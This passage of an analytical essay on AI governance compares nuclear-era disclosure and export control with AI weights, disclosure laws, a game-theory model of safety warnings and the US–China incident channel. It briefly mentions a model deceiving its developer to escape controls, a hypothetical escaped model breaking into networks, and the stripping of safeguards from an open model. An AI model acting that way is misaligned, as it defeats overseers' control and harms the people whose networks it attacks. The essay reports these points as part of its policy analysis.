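No court or government orders any of these flows. Chinese companies choose to publish their weights, and researchers choose to publish their papers. Distillation happens against the American developers' wishes, but it is more like Soviet engineers copying a Texas Instruments chip than like a compulsory licence. Distillation comes closest to forced disclosure when a Chinese company distils a closed American model and then publishes the result, because part of the American company's know-how then becomes public.

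Existing laws require much less disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documentation on request. The regulators must protect trade secrets, so rivals learn little.

American courts have come closer to the old antitrust remedies. Because Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, a federal judge ordered it in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, who could include AI companies. Google appealed. In a 2024 lawsuit, Elon Musk went further and asked a California court to make OpenAI keep its research and technology open to the public, but he withdrew the suit within months.

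Ordering an AI company to license its patents would transfer little of its know-how, because weights and training methods are mostly trade secrets that no patent describes. A court would have to order the company to hand over the weights and methods themselves, as the 1956 decree did with Western Electric's manufacturing drawings. Bell could limit those drawings to American licensees and lose little if one leaked, but a single leaked copy of the weights would give away the whole model.

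China's government has been moving towards more control over the release of AI models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the plan exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet.

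Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of open models abroad. If it did, foreign start-ups and research institutions would keep the models they had already downloaded but could lose access to better ones.

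### Plans modelled on Atoms for Peace

Several writers on AI are drawn to Eisenhower's idea of offering access in return for safeguards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes his 1953 speech as a model for the United States and its democratic allies. They would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, and they would share its benefits widely. They would also work together to keep chips and other essential inputs from states that did not take part. That last commitment makes the plan look more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group than Atoms for Peace, since Eisenhower had invited his main rival to join.

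*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. The paper compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2019. The bank holds low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons, so they have less need to build enrichment plants. Similarly, a country with guaranteed access to a good model might not feel it had to train its own. The paper acknowledges that the same system could be used for harm, and that many countries lack the infrastructure and training to benefit.

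The American government's plan is more commercial. In April 2026 the Commerce Department asked groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications to sell abroad. Approved packages could receive help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals for finance, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology (Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The International Trade Administration received 78 applications.

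Its stated purpose is to have the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. The United States had similar hopes for reactors that ran on American fuel. Nuclear history suggests that the success of such a bargain depends on what the supplier hands over.

| What the supplier provides | What inspectors could check | What the supplier could withdraw | How a recipient could divert it |
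|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | How many there are and where, but less easily what they compute | New chips, repairs and software updates | Resale, or secretly training a military model |
| Access to a closed model over the internet | Questions and answers that pass through the supplier's computers | The whole service, immediately | Training another model on the answers |
| Downloaded weights | Almost nothing once copies spread | Only later versions | Any use its hardware allows |

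Chips give suppliers some of the leverage that nuclear suppliers had over Sweden. Buyers want new chips every few years because old ones fall behind, much as power stations need fresh fuel. But chips already delivered keep working after a quarrel, as the heavy water in India's CIRUS reactor did. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advised Washington to keep building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in computing power. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment report recommends using chips to strike deals with undecided countries, but warns that loose controls would let smugglers supply China.

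Access over the internet seems the safest option because the supplier keeps the weights and can close an account, but users can still train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The answers resemble the plutonium that early American safeguards instructions overlooked, because both are by-products of legitimate use that can feed a separate programme. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models. These researchers had never promised peaceful use, and a supplier would find it hard to enforce such a promise against anyone who had made one.

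Any of these bargains also has to compete with freely available model weights. The United States lost influence over the Tarapur power station when France agreed to supply its fuel. A government that dislikes American conditions on AI can download a Chinese model that is several months older, without accepting any inspections. Chips are the most promising part of an access bargain because the government would still need them. However, it needs far fewer to run a model than to train one.

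### The argument over releasing weights

Supporters of open weights worry most about concentrated power. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that open models would spread AI's benefits and keep a few companies from controlling it. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends the letter as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta released its models. Meta also stood to gain, since it earned its money from advertising and releasing its models could weaken rivals that sold access to theirs.

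The argument does not depend on Zuckerberg's motives. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it, at what price and for what purposes, and its government may be able to overrule those decisions. A hospital or a small country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the American or Chinese government decides. The stakes would be higher still if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, a fear that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses. Widely available models would make such dominance harder to establish, though they could also make the race closer.

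Openness can also help defenders. A bank can use an open-weight model to search its own software for weaknesses without sending the code to a foreign company. Outside researchers can examine the model for hidden flaws, much as public testing made ciphers stronger. But a cipher's user still has a secret key after the design is public, and an open-weight model has no equivalent. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one.

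Two committees of the US House of Representatives, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), emphasise this problem in a November report on Chinese models. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks, and the committees' chairmen think AI would be harder to remove because anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also report that users can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars. They cite an American developer's finding that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as a model that, five months earlier, the industry had considered too dangerous for general release.

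The committees want American alternatives to Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. As an example of actual harm, they cite breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Press reports linked the attacker to a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals find such models useful, but they might also have succeeded with a closed model or older tools.

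An experiment by Epoch AI gives better evidence of what open weights add. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Developing the browser in public lets outsiders check the fixes, but it now also gives attackers time to exploit the flaws before users get the update.

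The gap between closed and open models gives defenders some time. If closed models can find a weakness six months before open ones can exploit it, software companies can use those months to repair it. But many organisations install updates late or never, so part of that time is wasted. A delay would help much less against biological threats, because the human body's weaknesses can't be repaired the way software can.

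The case for release is therefore strongest for models whose dangerous abilities are already common or easy to defend against. It weakens as a model approaches abilities that defenders cannot counter in time. Because a developer cannot take back a published model, uncertainty about the model's abilities favours waiting. Waiting mainly harms people without access to the closed models, which is a good reason to give trusted defenders early access.

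### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them acknowledge large differences between the two technologies. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are one kind of military technology, AI has uses throughout the economy, so restricting it would cost far more. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than international agencies usually work.

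Political conditions differ too. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a time when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI.

The most practical difference is that AI is harder to verify than nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure radiation, but chips emit no radiation and look the same whatever they are computing. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews still think that monitoring chips could make verification manageable. Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. A country that stole a reactor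 design still had to build the reactor, but one that downloads a model can skip training, the stage inspectors would have had the best chance of noticing.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a rival will reject any arrangement that seems to make one country's lead permanent. China would object to "Chips for Peace" for the same reason.

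Hatz also argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a useful lesson. That is fair, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to discredit, since both a match and a mismatch count in its favour. The nuclear record is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a buyer will need the supplier again. A chip buyer usually will, but a buyer who has already downloaded a model will not.

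## Warning rivals about dangerous AI: public reports, outside audits and the US–China channel

A warning that a model is dangerous also reveals that somebody has built a powerful model. American states and the European Union now make AI developers publish or report some of their safety test results, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. These arrangements call mainly for activity and safety disclosure, which revealed little in the nuclear cases. Such disclosure may reveal more in AI, because a developer usually discovers that a model is dangerous by testing how capable it is.

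### What developers must reveal, and to whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is strictest on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

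Other information goes only to officials. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls outside a test. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the company would not have to report a rival that quietly copied its model. The company also sends the office summaries of the risks from models it uses only in-house. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

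New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which nobody can tell from reading the framework alone.

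In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The US government has no comparable law, but it sees some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

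| Rule | What anyone can read | What only officials or auditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summary for each new frontier model | Incident reports; assessments of models used in-house |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Safety framework | Evidence for a yearly audit, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation; serious-incident reports |
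| US pre-release access | Nothing required | Access to the model before release |

Competitors can't copy anything from a confidential report, but it can't reassure them either. Chinese officials who know that American agencies examine new models for a month may even worry more, because the agencies could use a model's hacking skills before anyone else knows about them. Public frameworks reveal little know-how, since they mostly describe what a company would test for and how it would respond to a bad result. The risk summaries are more informative, because a rival can compare them with its own tests and judge how far behind it is.

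### How a warning can speed up a rival

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing models a laboratory that has found proof of a danger while testing an AI model and can publish a warning or stay silent. Defenders use a warning to protect themselves, for example by repairing software, but a competitor uses it to guess how advanced the laboratory is. Although the warning contains no instructions or performance scores, it suggests that the laboratory is ahead because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

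After a warning, the competitor decides whether to make its next investment sooner. Proof of danger makes rushing seem riskier, but signs of progress at the laboratory that gave the warning make catching up more valuable. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often than less advanced ones with the same evidence. The competitor knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would.

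Let q be the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories. The competitor accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least u, the *pursuit threshold*. If the competitor accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses K_L. A laboratory that warns gets a reward, b, which includes the value of preventing an accident and any publicity or subsidy. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.

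If q is no higher than u, a warning never leads to pursuit. If q is higher, the chance of pursuit after a warning is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and C = 5. Then b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4, so with a reward of 1, each warning has a 25 per cent chance of leading to pursuit. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 from pursuit. It therefore warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 0.5, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.25 and warns 15 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 dangerous findings, 600 come from advanced laboratories and 400 from the others, and each group publishes 60 warnings. The competitor puts the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory at 50 per cent, which leaves it indifferent between accelerating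 and waiting.

With a reward of 2, the chance of pursuit is 50 per cent. Each group publishes 120 warnings, so the competitor's belief is still 50 per cent, but it now accelerates 120 times instead of 30. Doubling the reward doubles the warnings and quadruples the accelerations. The chance of pursuit rises because, if it stayed at the old rate, the larger reward would draw in more advanced laboratories and make every warning worth pursuing. An official who looked only at the number of warnings and at who sent them would think the policy was working.

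More warnings do not always mean fewer accidents. In one of Ding's examples, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and an acceleration raises it by 4. With the figures above, the warnings from 1,000 dangerous findings would prevent 2.4 accidents on average whether the reward was 1 or 2, because the extra accelerations cancel the benefit of the extra warnings. If a law made laboratories publish every finding, the competitor's belief would be 60 per cent and it would always accelerate, causing ten more accidents than if nobody had warned.

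The case for compulsory publication is stronger for dangers that defenders can repair, such as software flaws, than for those they can do little about. If each warning helped defenders enough to cut the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, publishing everything would prevent ten accidents, while voluntary warnings with a reward of 1 would prevent about five.

A confidential channel lets a laboratory warn defenders without alerting its competitor. If it were the only channel, never leaked and carried the same reward of 2, laboratories would report 400 of the 1,000 findings and cause no accelerations. It also helps alongside public warnings, even if it reaches fewer defenders and is worth slightly less to the laboratory, say 1.8. Some advanced laboratories then switch to it, total reports rise from 240 to 368, and the chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from 50 to 10 per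 cent. The competitor's belief after a public warning stays at 50 per cent.

Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident whenever the laboratory's only reward for warning is preventing a shared accident. The laboratory would accept the cost of warning and the pursuit that follows only if it expected the warning to do more good than harm. But publicity and subsidies can make a warning worthwhile for the laboratory even when it increases the danger.

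Nobody has measured q or u for a real laboratory, so the direction of these results matters more than the numbers. The model assumes one warning and one competitor that can still catch up. If the lead were too large, a warning might discourage the competitor instead. With several competitors that face different costs, the belief would rise somewhat with the reward. Confidential reports can also leak, and real warnings often come with performance results, which directly reveal progress to a competitor.

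### Mythos, Navier–Stokes and a redacted assessment

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. Anthropic shared details of the unrepaired flaws privately, but, as Ding points out, it also published summaries of the model's test results. Competitors could therefore learn about Anthropic's progress from those summaries instead of inferring it from the warning. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

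Altman had a commercial reason to dismiss a rival's announcement, but he identified a reward that Ding's assurance rules out, since Anthropic could gain customers and attention as well as safer software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity. This is weak evidence of pursuit, because the programme had been running since February and wider access can help defenders. The public record does not show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response.

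In a better-documented case, OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing a rumour that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough. About 10,000 AI agents found a solution in 88 hours, and OpenAI published it on 8 September. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

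OpenAI's account implies that news that the problem was within reach was enough to start the effort, while Buckmaster's implies that some know-how spread too. On both accounts, a competitor reacted to a sign of progress within days, much faster than the Soviet Union or the United States could react to news of a reactor or a rocket. But the prize was a mathematical solution with no obvious danger, so the episode can't show how a laboratory would respond to a warning that going faster was unsafe.

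In November Anthropic tried to let an outsider publish a conclusion without the evidence that rivals could use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster.

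The redactions withheld know-how but still disclosed a statement about capability. That statement may influence competitors, since a laboratory that doubted whether automating its research was worth the money now has an outside estimate suggesting that it is. Because of the redactions, other researchers must take much of METR's estimate on trust. The estimate is more believable because METR contradicted Anthropic, concluding that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

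This resembles the outside evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggest to help rivals detect cheating sooner. It would support mutual restraint only if competitors accepted similar evaluations. If a report covers only Anthropic, Chinese developers learn that an American company is speeding up, but Anthropic learns nothing comparable about them.

### What the United States and China agreed

The American and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the current talks grew out of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first AI session under the trade consultations in September. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

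President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American government promised another exchange "by November 2026" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese government promised an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

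The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China kept "artificial intelligence" in its own statement. The difference probably has no practical effect. Neither government defined what counts as an incident, which matters more. A model escaping from a company's computers presumably would count, but it is less clear whether a theft of weights or a failed safety test would.

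Xinhua's Chinese-language announcement, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), adds that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If an AI system disrupted a military network, officials might not know whether to use the military line or the AI channel.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US–China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements still did not explain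 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control.

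Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a November 2024 agreement between the two countries to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has explained how the other could check that it was keeping the promise.

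It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the November exchange the governments had promised. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of officials or said that the incident channel was working. The presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### When a rival would believe an alert

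A rival can use radar to confirm a missile-launch notice, but it can check an alert about an AI incident only if the incident reaches its own computers rather than staying inside a company's data centre. If an American model escaped and began breaking into Chinese networks, for example, Chinese investigators could compare the American alert with their own records.

Even then, an attacker could send the same alert as cover, so an alert is probably most believable when it helps the recipient stop the problem. As an illustration, suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion and think it equally likely to be an attack or an accident. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one with 40 per cent of attacks. An alert would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 33 per cent. An attacker would be much less willing to send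 an alert with technical details that let China block the intruder. If the officials expected such an alert with only 5 per cent of attacks, but still after 80 per cent of accidents, receiving one would lower their estimate to about 6 per cent.

The alert must also arrive in time. A model could spread between networks within hours, so California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines would be far too slow. The US–China channel has no published deadline. The two countries have disagreed over whether a few hours' notice of a submarine missile test was enough, and a duty to report AI incidents without a set deadline would make a similar dispute likely.

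A government also has to learn of a problem before it can report it. The company running the model would usually notice first, and American state laws require it to tell state officials, who do not run the channel. Somebody would have to pass the report to Washington and decide whether to inform Beijing. An official there would then have to get it to the people defending the affected networks. A warning sent to a trade ministry could fail to reach them, much as the notice of Norway's 1995 rocket launch failed to reach the people who needed it.

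Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that American and Chinese officials need a habit of talking. They could develop it by sending routine messages through the AI channel, as the American and Russian risk reduction centres did, perhaps with regular drills and notices of large security tests that a rival might mistake for attacks. Without this practice, the channel's first real message might arrive during a crisis, when officials would be most suspicious of it. A written agreement doesn't guarantee a working channel, since the Joint Data Exchange Center had a much more detailed one and never opened.

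The channel also lacks the main advantage of a confidential report in Ding's model, because the recipient is the rival. Either government could tell its own developers what an alert revealed about the other country's model, so both have a reason to delay alerts or leave out useful details. The answer may be to limit the detail, as with notices of submarine launches under the 1988 missile agreement. An AI alert could describe what a system was doing, which networks it had reached and how to block it, but leave out the model's size, training and test results.

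The two governments would trust each other most easily about incidents that neither had caused. Suppose criminals adapted an open-weight model to attack banks in both countries. Each government would want the other to know that it was not behind the attack, and both would gain from sharing ways to stop it. They could still quarrel over blame. In the same interview about human control of military AI, Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

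### Safety research that rivals can share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would cover safety methods as well as alerts. Some of these methods also make AI more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was safety research but also improved the models' performance. Sharing such a method could advance AI everywhere, or help the country that was behind catch up. Joint work can also expose military secrets, and a dishonest partner could plant a hidden weakness in software that both countries use.

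Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as whether a group of chips is doing what its owner says, and protocols are agreed procedures. Researchers can work on both without telling a partner how to train a better model, much as American officials could describe weapon locks without revealing warhead designs.

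Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may be sensitive, because its questions show which steps experts consider difficult. Governments could keep the questions secret and compare how they run the tests, including how many attempts a model gets and which tools it can use. They would learn less about each other's models, but each could find mistakes in its own methods.

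Joint work on verification has a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured the force of underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment let them test their instruments before either government had to rely on them, and the results helped with later arms control agreements. American and Chinese researchers could similarly test a monitoring device on chips running nothing secret, and each team could try to deceive it.

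Such research could build on existing collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less.

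Their study compares the risks of cooperation but does not investigate its benefits, so cooperating on a subject could be safe and still not be worth the effort. Verification is probably worth the effort, because the United States and China could not rely on an agreement to limit dangerous AI without some way to check compliance. But better verification tools alone would not make either government want limits. In September, when the two presidents agreed on the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.
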